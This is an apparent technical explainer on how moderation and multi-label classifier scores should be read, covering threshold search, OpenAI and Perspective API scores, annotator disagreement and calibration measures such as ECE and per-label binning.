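Lipton and colleagues assigned 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles, using a separate threshold for each heading to maximise macro-F1. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold was 0.458. The classifier had no useful information about "Platypus", so the best F1 was 0.0005 and the threshold was 0.0002, which led it to assign that heading to more than a third of the test articles. This was correct for maximising macro-F1, because flagging everything is the best policy for a label on which the scores are uninformative. Maximising micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before computing one F1, would have meant never assigning the heading.

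Setting thresholds by search has another weakness for rare labels, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. If the scores carry no information, the best threshold flags everything, but a very high threshold can beat it on a sample if the top-scoring example happens to be positive. The chance of this doesn't shrink until the sample has about (1 − b)/b² examples, where b is the base rate. At the 0.48% rate of violence in OpenAI's traffic, that is about 43,000 texts.

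Validation sets are often far smaller. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) chooses thresholds on 200 examples, in which a label with a base rate of 2% would appear about four times. It tries one threshold per label and two options that need less data: a single threshold for all labels, and the threshold at which the average number of predicted labels equals the average number of true ones.

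A typical recent classifier combines several of these steps. *SRCWDNet* (Amir, November 2026) describes a network that tags satellite images with labels such as cropland, road and greenhouse. Amir trained it with an asymmetric loss (exponents 1 and 4, margin 0.05), applied temperature scaling on validation data, and then picked the threshold with the highest F1 for each label. The average F1 across labels, weighted by label frequency, was 0.937 on one collection of images and 0.872 on another.

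The temperature scaling cannot have turned these scores into probabilities. In Ben-Baruch and colleagues' form of the loss, those settings make a score of 0.5 correspond to a true probability of about 0.15. Dividing logits by a constant leaves a logit of 0 unchanged, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. This doesn't affect the flags, because the threshold search works on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. The asymmetric loss doesn't always improve results, either. Adding it to an otherwise complete network slightly lowered Amir's F1, from 0.932 to 0.929 on one collection and from 0.867 to 0.861 on the other, and only adding a further term to the loss raised F1 above its earlier level.

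### What OpenAI has told developers

OpenAI has described its moderation scores in three different ways. In its older documentation, reproduced in the DeepLearning.AI forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI called them raw scores that denote the model's confidence and "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

In May 2024, Jimstacy2 asked on a Microsoft forum how to match OpenAI's moderation scores to the severity levels in Microsoft's own filter (*OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, 2024). A Microsoft employee repeated OpenAI's warning but suggested a rough conversion in which scores up to 0.3 are safe or low, scores from 0.3 to 0.7 are medium, and scores above 0.7 are high.

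This treats the probability that a label applies as a measure of how serious the content is, but a classifier can be very sure that a text contains mild violence. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tests a similar conversion on texts about suicide. It takes the higher of OpenAI's scores for self-harm and self-harm intent and cuts it at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to separate four levels: risk indicators, ideation, behaviour and attempt. The researchers chose these cuts by eye from a plot of the scores. The scores for ideation and behaviour overlapped so much that no fixed threshold cleanly separated neighbouring levels.

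In September 2024, OpenAI released a new moderation model and said its scores more accurately represented the probability of a policy violation. OpenAI wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* that thresholds set with one model "should work very similarly" with later ones. If 0.8 means 80% for every model, a threshold chosen by weighing false positives against missed violations doesn't need to change with the model.

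The 2026 guide contains neither the old warning nor the 2024 claim. OpenAI defines each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category, and advises developers to treat scores as "signals for your application's policy". It also warns that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time", because it plans to keep upgrading the model. The guide still had this wording on November 24, 2026. A developer who believed the 2024 notice would not expect to need such recalibration.

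The performance figures that OpenAI published in June 2026 also fit better with reading the scores as a ranking. They give the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds and depends only on the order of the scores. It ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.875 for violence. The document has no calibration figures, so a developer can't learn from it whether 0.8 means 80%. Some software treats the scores as if it does. *OpenAI moderation*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a tool that calls the service, describes the category scores as calibrated, and the tool uses the highest one as the overall risk.

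### Users without a threshold

OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds it uses to set its own flags. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, the user whose image was flagged at 0.35 asked whether a score of 0.5 for sexual content meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The reply proposed that OpenAI return each category's threshold with its score.

In *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, the developer of a support bot for a Brazilian company reports that the service flagged a customer's message about a faulty time clock, with a score of 0.356 for violence. The developer suspected the Portuguese verb for clocking in, which also means to hit someone. Another user reports that a request to write in the style of *The Simpsons* was flagged for violence at 35%. Together with the image at 0.35, these cases suggest that the threshold for violence is no higher than about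 0.35.

Harmless messages with such scores don't indicate bad calibration, since a well-calibrated classifier would give a score of 0.356 to about 64 harmless messages in every 100 with that score. The developer of the support bot responded by blocking only messages that scored above 0.5. Under the cost rule, that threshold treats a missed threat and a blocked customer as equally bad. This may suit a support bot, but the developer had no labelled examples to test the threshold on and was asking other users about good practice.

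A carefully chosen threshold can become useless when the model changes. According to *Moderation Model Changed*, OpenAI gave users a day's notice in August 2023 that it would replace the model behind one of its two moderation options. It told them that no action was required and that anyone who preferred a fixed version could switch to the other option. After the 2024 upgrade, a user who replied to OpenAI's notice ran the same text through the old and new models. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, and the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. With a threshold of 0.4 for both categories, a developer would have seen two flags from the old model and only the harassment flag from the new one. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, no single correction applied to every category could have restored the old behaviour.

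adharbertwork, in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, described the same problem at scale. This user checked a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds, which had produced about 10 flags a day. With the new model the same system flagged about 1,000, and raising the thresholds hadn't solved it. Another user replied that the new model had its own scale and that all custom thresholds had to be set again.

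Someone who treats scores as a ranking can set thresholds for a new model without knowing what either model's scale means. They can run a stored sample of past items through the new model and choose, for each category, the threshold that flags as many items as before. If the two models rank items alike, they will flag nearly the same items. If they don't, the counts will match but the flagged items will differ, and only a labeled sample will show which model's choices are better.

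## The score as the share of people who would apply the label

Google's documentation for Perspective API, its free comment-scoring service, explained that the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 for toxicity, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. A GitHub user quoted this passage and asked whether another toxicity classifier's scores meant the same thing, and someone confirmed that they did. Researchers have also interpreted scores this way. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes a score of 0.8 to mean that about 80% of users would judge a tweet toxic, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a score of 0.7 the same way.

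A label share is also a probability, but of the different event that a person picked at random would apply the label. Perspective API's home page similarly describes the score as the likelihood that "someone" will perceive the text as toxic.

The main advantage of this reading is that one can check a single score. Anyone who doubts that 80% of people would call a comment toxic can show it to a few hundred of them and count. One outcome can't show whether 0.860 was a good probability for the war film frame, and a ranking score has no meaning on its own.

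Reading the score as a share of people also fits labels about people's reactions. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. If half of the readers would leave and half would stay, neither half is obviously mistaken, and a score of 0.5 describes the situation better than a yes or a no.

### Training on fractions of raters

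Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, used shares of raters as training labels. According to a copy of Google's documentation kept by ModsysML, a developer tool, three to ten crowd workers rated each comment, and the label was the fraction who tagged it as toxic. If six of ten raters tagged a comment as toxic, its label was 0.6.

Each comment in the Civil Comments dataset has seven labels (toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content), and each label is the fraction of raters who applied it, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. The roughly two million comments come from a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. The plugin's operator released the comments when it shut the plugin down, and Jigsaw had people rate them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with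 Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that the raters followed Perspective's published guidelines. Jigsaw later released the individual ratings of almost 9,000 people, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

Binary cross-entropy also works when the target is a fraction between 0 and 1, so the network and the loss can stay the same. If a fraction s of the raters applied the label, the loss has the same form as the expected loss for a yes-or-no label, with s in place of the true probability, so it is lowest when the score equals s. For a group of comments that the network can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when the score equals their average fraction. If Jigsaw picks raters at random from some population, the fraction equals the population's share on average, so the best score is the expected share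 of that population who would apply the label. A majority-vote target would instead record a 6-to-4 vote for the label as 1.

Fractional targets also weaken one cause of overconfidence, which is that a target of 1 or 0 pushes the logit away from zero without limit. When the target is 0.6, the loss is lowest at a logit of 0.41, so a network that memorises the comment will stop there. Comments whose annotators all agree still have targets of 1 or 0, so the problem remains for them.

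Researchers often discard the fraction of annotators who applied a label and keep only the majority's view. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) does this with the 448,000 Civil Comments it uses.

Even a perfectly trained network outputs only an *expected* share. Suppose it can't recognise sarcasm, and that among 100 similar comments, 50 are sincere insults that everyone finds toxic and 50 are jokes that nobody does. The best score for each is 0.5, although readers agree about every comment. Google's advice to moderators mixed disagreement among readers with uncertainty in the model. It described comments scored 0.9 as ones that 9 out of 10 people would consider toxic, but comments between 0.3 and 0.7 as ones about which the model is uncertain. A score of 0.5 means readers disagree under the first description, while under the second a better model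 might have scored the comment 0.1 or 0.9.

### How often people disagree

Reading a score as a share of people is useful mainly when people disagree, because otherwise almost every share would be close to 0 or 1. People often disagree about toxicity. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and their ratings differed on 85% of them. Even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", only 28% received that rating from all five.

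The 85% would be lower for ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately took half of their comments from those with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, where a pilot study had found raters most divided. The 85% also includes comments that one rater called "slightly toxic" and the other four called "not at all toxic". Serious division was less common, with 7.5% of comments having a variance of 3.0 or more across their five ratings, out of a maximum of 4.8 on the 0 to 4 scale.

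People who agreed that a comment was toxic rarely agreed on what was wrong with it. Participants could tick any of five categories: insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexual harassment. Of the comments that all five raters considered toxic, 0.4% received the same categories from everyone. Exact agreement is a strict test, since there are 31 ways to tick at least one of five boxes. But agreement was also low as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The median group of raters had a kappa of 0.10, and the highest group had 0.57.

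This affects multi-label classifiers in particular, because they score each subcategory separately. Suppose 90% of people find a comment toxic, but some tick "insult", others "identity attack" and others "threat", and the most common of these gets 40%. Scores of 0.9 for toxicity and 0.4 for the highest subcategory would both be correct. A platform that flags only comments with a subcategory score above 0.5 would miss this one.

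Experts disagree as well. In October 2025, OpenAI reported working with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)). Those who rated the model's replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). If the verdicts were yes or no and the experts split in the same proportion on every reply, 74% agreement, the midpoint, would mean that about 85% of them gave one verdict and 15% the other.

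That figure is for judgments of ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show how often clinicians would agree that a user's message contains, say, suicidal intent. It also isn't corrected for chance. If each expert approved a random 80% of replies, two of them would agree 68% of the time.

### Measuring a score against all the votes

When people disagree, a classifier that reproduces their votes exactly can look badly calibrated. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a task that asks whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They used about 1,500 sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators, with 100 new votes on each. They compared RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, with an "oracle" that outputs the fraction of people who chose each answer.

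The oracle had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14, because the reference label is the majority's answer. The oracle's top answer always matches that label, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is the share of people who chose that label, which must have averaged about 75%, and the difference counts as error. Its ECE would be zero only if its confidence were 100% on every example, even where people disagreed.

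Baan and colleagues proposed three measures that compare the scores with the votes on each input:

- The entropy error is the difference between how spread out the scores are and how spread out the votes are. It doesn't show whether the classifier favours the same answers as people do.
- The ranking score is the share of inputs for which the classifier puts all the answers in the same order as the voters.
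- The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute differences between scores and vote fractions. If people split 70/20/10 and the classifier outputs 90/5/5, the error is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20.

For a single yes-or-no label, the distribution error is the gap between the score and the share. The table gives their results, with the sizes of the entropy error and the distribution error averaged over all pairs. The middle column is for RoBERTa after temperature scaling.

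| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but only slightly reduced its distance from the votes. It left fewer very large errors, but also fewer pairs on which the model was almost exactly right. As an example of a good result, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and treated the resulting vote fractions as a classifier's output. With or without scaling, RoBERTa's largest errors were much larger than those of the samples.

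The distribution error is not a proper scoring rule when there are few votes, although Baan and colleagues call it one. Suppose 20% of people would apply a label and three people vote. All three say no 51% of the time, so a classifier minimises its expected distance from the share of yes votes by scoring 0 instead of 0.2. Squaring the difference would avoid this, because the average squared difference is lowest when the score equals the mean share of yes votes, which is 0.2.

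Disagreement among raters also inflates accuracy figures. If every comment in a test set splits its raters 4 to 1, a classifier that always predicts the majority label is 100% accurate against that label but matches only 80% of the individual ratings. No classifier that gives every rater the same verdict could match more. To correct for this, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate how often annotators would contradict themselves if asked again, remove that noise, and compare the classifier's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) reports that they tried this on three social computing tasks and two classic machine learning tasks, and that it drastically reduced the reported performance. On comment toxicity, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless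 one, fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

### Did Perspective's scores match the shares?

If a Perspective score of 0.9 meant that 9 out of 10 people would call a comment toxic, a majority of five raters would do so for about 99% of comments with that score. Kumar and colleagues found that only 51% of comments scored 0.9 or more had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or higher. Perspective also gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though everyone who rated the comment found it not at all toxic.

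Some of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Kumar and colleagues counted "slightly toxic" as benign, while a rater who has to answer yes or no might well say yes. Jigsaw's raters were also different people judging different comments, mostly from Wikipedia and news sites. But that difference supports a weaker version of the claim, that a score of 0.9 means nine out of ten of Jigsaw's raters would apply the label to a comment like those in the training data.

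Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, argue that a Perspective score doesn't match the prevalence of toxicity, its severity, or agreement among annotators. They cite Jigsaw's 2017 technical documentation, according to which Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. By contrast, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a widely used test of language models, relied on Perspective because its scores could be read as probabilities of toxicity. Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to observed frequencies.

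Both accounts could be true. If Jigsaw fitted its curve to the balanced set, the scores would be calibrated there but too high in a stream where toxic comments are rare. And if the comments in that set were marked either toxic or non-toxic, the curve would turn scores into the probability that a comment would be marked toxic, even though the network was trained on the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic.

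Score changes after retraining are further evidence against reading a score as the share of people who would apply the label. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the texts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues put the net fall in toxic prompts at 49%. Attitudes change, but hardly enough to halve the number of toxic prompts in a few years, so at least one version's scores must have been far from the true shares.

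Google is now retiring the service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day, offers no help with migration, and attributes the decision to lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and after the shutdown nobody will be able to rerun the scoring behind them. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record for comparison.

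They also set out requirements for a successor. One is that a score should reflect how much people agree instead of the model's confidence, which would make Google's claim about Perspective a design rule. Another is that developers should document systematic disagreement, by annotator identity and by the group a text targets, and carry it through to the results instead of averaging it away. The two requirements are in tension because a single label share is an average.

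### Whose share

"8 out of 10 people" doesn't specify which people. Kumar and colleagues estimated how the odds of rating a random comment as toxic varied with each trait, holding the others fixed. Compared with people without the trait, the odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants, 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. They were 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others targeted. If 40% of people who are not LGBTQ+ find a comment toxic, the 1.64 ratio implies that 52% of otherwise similar LGBTQ+ people would, so the majority view differs between the two groups.

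Jigsaw didn't document its annotators' demographics, so Perspective's users couldn't tell whose opinions the scores reflected. For languages in which it had little forum data, Google machine-translated English comments and kept their labels, so a score in such a language might reflect the reactions of people who had read the training comments in English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

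The usual reply is to name the group and train on its members' ratings. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes three models, each trained on ratings from a different pool (LGBTQ, African-American or control). The researchers tested how well each model ranked toxic comments that don't mention an identity above harmless comments that do. The LGBTQ-pool model did better than the control model for comments containing "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim", and slightly better for "gay".

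Kumar and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of keeping Perspective's scores and changing the threshold. A single threshold for everyone had an accuracy of 0.37 in predicting which comments participants did not want to see. Separate thresholds by age, the most useful trait, raised accuracy by about a fifth, and a threshold for each individual raised it to 0.68. The researchers appear to have chosen each person's threshold on the same 20 or so comments they used to measure its accuracy, which would inflate the accuracy of the individual thresholds most. Still, most of the group thresholds brought only small gains, which suggests that specifying a demographic group helps less than one might hope, because people within a group also disagree.

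### How many raters a share needs

With five raters, the share who apply a label can take only six values. If 60% of a population would apply the label, the share among five random raters has a standard error of 0.22, so shares of 0.4 and 0.8 are both common. With 100 raters, the standard error is 0.05.

Kumar and colleagues chose five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. After five ratings, the share of raters who found a comment toxic was within 10% of its ten-rater value for 78% of the comments, compared with 37% after two. However, the ten ratings include the first five, so the two values would tend to be close even if ten raters were far too few.

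The number of votes per comment matters less for training than for evaluation. The expected loss has the same minimum whether each comment has one random vote or ten, because sampling errors average out over similar comments. A developer collecting 10,000 votes may therefore do better with one vote on each of 10,000 comments than with ten on each of 1,000. But a single vote gives a target of 0 or 1, which a large network can memorise.

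The errors don't cancel in a test set used to check individual scores. A classifier that correctly outputs 0.6 appears to be wrong by 0.17 on average when checked against five votes, and by 0.04 when checked against 100. At the rate Kumar and colleagues paid, $1 for 20 ratings, collecting 100 votes on each of 1,000 comments would cost $5,000 before fees. A company that sells a moderation service can afford that, and Baan and colleagues recommend collecting many votes for at least a small test set.

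### Votes and written rules

For many labels, the share of people who would apply them doesn't determine whether they are correct. If a frog called in a forest recording, the label for its species is correct even if 70% of listeners miss the call. Moderation labels fall between matters of fact like this and matters of opinion, because platforms write definitions for them. A platform that bans threats of violence doesn't intend to allow a threat just because most readers take it for a joke.

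People can also judge a comment toxic without wanting it removed for everyone. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 30% of participants would never remove a comment from a platform, and about a tenth of those had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments rated at least "slightly toxic". A label share of 0.9 for toxicity therefore doesn't mean that 90% of people would remove the comment.

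The best defense of label shares is that annotators have to interpret any written rule, and their votes show where it is unclear. But this works only if the annotators are applying that rule. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as rude *and* likely to make people leave, but let its annotators apply the label if either condition held. The votes therefore measured a broader idea of toxicity than the public definition.

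Newer moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take the written policy as part of their input, so each platform can supply its own definition. Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and they want affected communities to help define toxicity instead. But a community can help write a rule without voting on every comment. The rule should then determine the label, and the votes of people trained to apply it are better used to find passages of the rule that need rewriting. If trained annotators split 5 to 5 on whether a war photograph counts as graphic, the platform's definition of "graphic" is too vague, and a classifier score of 0.5 correctly reflects that vagueness.

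## Do scores match observed frequencies for each label?

With enough labelled images, you can check whether a classifier's scores behave as probabilities by grouping the images by score and counting how many in each group have the label. But the usual way of combining these counts into one number can make a badly calibrated multi-label classifier look almost perfect, because most labels are absent from most inputs.

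### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines ECE as the average gap between a score and the frequency of the label among inputs with exactly that score. Few inputs share exactly the same score, so researchers use groups of similar scores, called bins, as Guo and colleagues did. For one label, the estimate is

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |f_m − s_m|,

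where the sum runs over the bins, n_m is the number of inputs in bin m, n is the total number of inputs, f_m is the share of the bin's inputs that carry the label, and s_m is their average score. Suppose 60 inputs have an average score of 0.2 and 18 of them carry the label, while 40 inputs have an average score of 0.9 and 30 of them carry it. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

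Binning introduces its own errors. The frequency in a small bin depends partly on chance, and opposite errors within a bin can cancel. If 45 of 50 inputs scored 0.8 carry the label, and so do 40 of 50 inputs scored 0.9, a bin that holds all 100 has an average score and a frequency of 0.85, so it looks calibrated even though both scores are off by 0.1.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the label's frequency on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) includes these diagrams for four classifiers that identify birds in outdoor recordings. Two were mostly overconfident and two were consistently underconfident.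 ECE can't distinguish these cases because it uses absolute gaps. Schwinger and colleagues therefore also averaged the signed gaps, but that average can be zero when overconfidence in some bins offsets underconfidence in others.

### Pooling labels

A researcher can bin a multi-label classifier's scores separately for each label or pool them across labels. Suppose labels A and B each get a score of 0.7 on 100 inputs, and A is correct for 50 of its inputs and B for 90. The shared bin then has 140 positives out of 200, or 70%, so the pooled ECE is 0 even though each label's scores are off by 0.2. A platform that has calculated from its costs that it should flag anything with a probability above 0.6 would wrongly flag all 100 inputs for A, where the observed frequency is 0.5.

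*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, by Sophie Henning and colleagues, criticises earlier work on image tagging, including a study by Cheng and Vasconcelos, for pooling labels in this way. Cheng and Vasconcelos's best classifier has a calibration error of 4.2% on MS-COCO, but the error could be larger on some of the 80 labels. Their finding that the asymmetric loss calibrates badly still holds, because pooling can lower the measured error but never raise it. The gap in a shared bin is never larger than the average of the separate labels' gaps, weighted by their numbers of inputs. The 30.6% error of the asymmetric loss would therefore be at least as large if they had binned each label separately.

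### Easy negatives

Binning each label separately doesn't solve the other problem, which comes from the weights in the formula. Suppose a classifier gives a label 0.001 on 9,900 inputs that don't carry it and 0.9 on 100 inputs, of which 50 do. The ECE is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.005.

When the classifier gives the label a high score, it is wrong half the time, but those cases have only 1% of the weight in the average gap between score and frequency. Using bins with equal numbers of inputs doesn't help. With ten bins of 1,000, the last one holds all 100 high scores and 900 low ones. Its average score is 0.091 and the label's frequency in it is 0.050, and the average gap over the ten bins is again 0.005.

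Ullah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, found the same effect in a real classifier. They studied extreme multi-label classification, in which a classifier chooses from thousands or millions of labels. On a collection of European Union legal documents with 3,956 possible labels, the Renee model had an ECE of 0.05% over all labels but 9.25% over the five highest-scoring labels for each document. The average document has 5.3 labels, so giving every label a score of 0 would produce an ECE of only 0.13% over all labels.

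A low ECE is therefore almost automatic for a rare label. If a bird calls in one recording in a thousand, a classifier that always scores it 0 has an ECE of 0.001 and misses every call. This may partly explain why Schwinger and colleagues found, to their surprise, that calibration seemed better for less frequent species. Henning and colleagues found the same pattern on news stories and hospital records when they used bins of equal size, and attributed it to the many easy negatives.

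Ullah and colleagues deal with easy negatives by measuring calibration only on the k labels with the highest scores, with k set to 1, 3 or 5. This suits a system that shows users its top five suggestions, but it suits medical coding less well because the number of codes varies widely between records (16 on average, with a standard deviation of 8). Any fixed k leaves out relevant codes for some patients and includes easy negatives for others. The measure also pools labels, so it can't show whether the scores for a particular label are well calibrated.

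Choosing the highest score also introduces an error of its own. In an example from Ullah and colleagues, label 1 scores 0.7 on two equally common inputs. Its true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7, so it is calibrated. Label 2's scores equal its true probabilities, 0.9 on the first input and 0.4 on the second, so it is calibrated too. But label 1 has the highest score only on the second input, where its 0.7 is above the true probability of 0.6. A user who sees only the top label therefore can't rely on calibration figures for individual labels.

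### Separate bins for each label

Henning and colleagues propose a measure that keeps all the predictions but gives equal weight to the cases where the classifier assigns the label and the cases where it doesn't. They compute it as follows:

1. Take one label and split the inputs into positive predictions, with scores of 0.5 or more, and negative predictions, with scores below 0.5.
2. Divide the positive predictions into five bins with equal numbers of inputs, and do the same with the negative predictions.
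3. If either group is too small to put at least five inputs in each bin, use fewer bins. A label with fewer than ten positive predictions gets one positive and one negative bin. A label that the classifier never predicts gets ten negative bins.
4. Find the gap between average score and observed frequency in each bin, and take the plain average of the gaps, without weighting by size.
5. Repeat for every label and average the results.

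In the example with the easy negatives, the 100 high scores fill five bins of 20, and the 9,900 low scores fill five bins of 1,980. If the 50 positives are spread evenly across the five high-score bins, the gap is 0.4 in each of those bins and 0.001 in each of the others. The average of the ten gaps is 0.2, forty times the ordinary ECE. In the pooling example, labels A and B each have an error of 0.2, so their average is also 0.2.

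The new scheme also leaves fewer bins with little data. On a development set of news stories, 73% of the non-empty fixed-width bins held ten inputs or fewer, compared with 22% under the new scheme. A bin of three inputs is nearly useless for estimating a frequency. If the true frequency is 0.5, the observed frequency can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it will be off by 0.25 on average.

The split at 0.5 is less suitable for a platform that flags posts for self-harm at a threshold of 0.05. The platform flags posts that score between 0.05 and 0.5, but those scores fall into the negative bins, usually among many more scores near zero. Henning and colleagues suggest splitting at the threshold in use and comparing different models only at the same threshold, since the measured error depends partly on it.

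### News topics and medical codes

Henning and colleagues first tested their measure on RCV1, a collection of about 800,000 news stories with 103 topic labels. They trained BERT, a text model from 2018, on about 21,000 stories and tested it on 781,261. The table gives averages over five training runs, with micro-F1 and macro-F1 in percent and errors in percentage points. Rare topics are the 36 with fewer than 100 training stories.

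| Training method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Error, all topics | Error, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 86.2 | 67.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Positives weighted by 2 | 85.9 | 68.7 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Positives weighted by rarity | 84.0 | 67.2 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Cross-entropy, rare topics oversampled | 86.2 | 68.7 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss, exponent 2 | 86.7 | 68.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

Weighting by rarity did the most harm. For a topic that applies to 1% of the training stories, the weight was 51, so in theory a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 2%. The classifier therefore assigned too many labels. Its macro-averaged recall rose from 65.9% to 77.0%, but its precision fell from 71.9% to 61.4%.

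Focal loss had the lowest error and the highest micro-F1. It also reduced the error of HiDEC, a model built for topics arranged in a hierarchy, from 9.4 to 7.6 when it replaced the loss designed for that model. The best BERT classifier was still off by more than five points on average, so a score of 0.80 on a topic doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the topic applies.

The second dataset, MIMIC-III, contains about 53,000 hospital records with 8,930 diagnosis and procedure codes. The weights for rare codes were so large that training failed. For a code that appears in one of 45,336 training records, the weight is over 22,000. On the development set, the weighted classifier had a micro-F1 of 0.4% and a calibration error of 42.7 points, compared with 40.8% and 3.2 points for plain cross-entropy.

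The test results compare BiomedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, with PLM-ICD, which adds a design for coding long records. The frequent codes are the 144 with at least 1,000 training examples, and the rare ones are the 7,909 with fewer than 100.

| Model and loss | Macro-F1 | Error, all codes | Error, frequent codes | Error, rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedBERT, cross-entropy | 10.6 | 3.8 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
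| BiomedBERT, focal loss | 10.9 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| PLM-ICD, cross-entropy | 18.0 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| PLM-ICD, focal loss | 20.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The errors for separate groups of codes are more useful than the error for all codes. Rare codes make up 89% of the list, and when a classifier never predicts a code, all ten of its bins contain scores near zero and its error is close to zero. BiomedBERT has a lower error for all codes than PLM-ICD, but PLM-ICD did better on frequent codes (9.6 points against 14.4) and on the 877 codes of medium frequency (14.5 against 16.3), where BiomedBERT often gave scores well above zero. PLM-ICD also found more of the codes. With cross-entropy, both models have lower errors for all codes than BERT had on news topics, but that comparison is unreliable for the same reason. The equal weighting fixes the problem of easy negatives within a label, but averaging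 over thousands of labels that the classifier never predicts brings it back.

Henning and colleagues also asked two large language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, to name the topics of 5,000 news stories. They got a confidence for each topic either from the probability of the first token of its name or by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1, and neither method was consistently better. Without examples in the prompt, the models had calibration errors of 20 to 28 points and macro-F1 scores of 39% to 46%. Adding similar stories with their correct topics reduced the errors to between 8.0 and 9.8 points and raised macro-F1 to about 62%, a far larger difference than the one between the two models. On the same stories, BERT trained with focal loss had an error of 6.7 points and a macro-F1 of 67%, though newer language models may well do better than the two tested.

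These errors all measure agreement with the recorded label, so here too a classifier that reproduces human disagreement can look miscalibrated, as Henning and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why focal loss can calibrate better than cross-entropy

Focal loss could beat cross-entropy, even though only cross-entropy is strictly proper, because the guarantee for a strictly proper loss concerns the average over all possible inputs, and a network trains on a limited sample. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports an extreme case in which image classifiers trained with the Muon optimiser reached almost zero calibration error on the training data, while their calibration error on test data stayed high.

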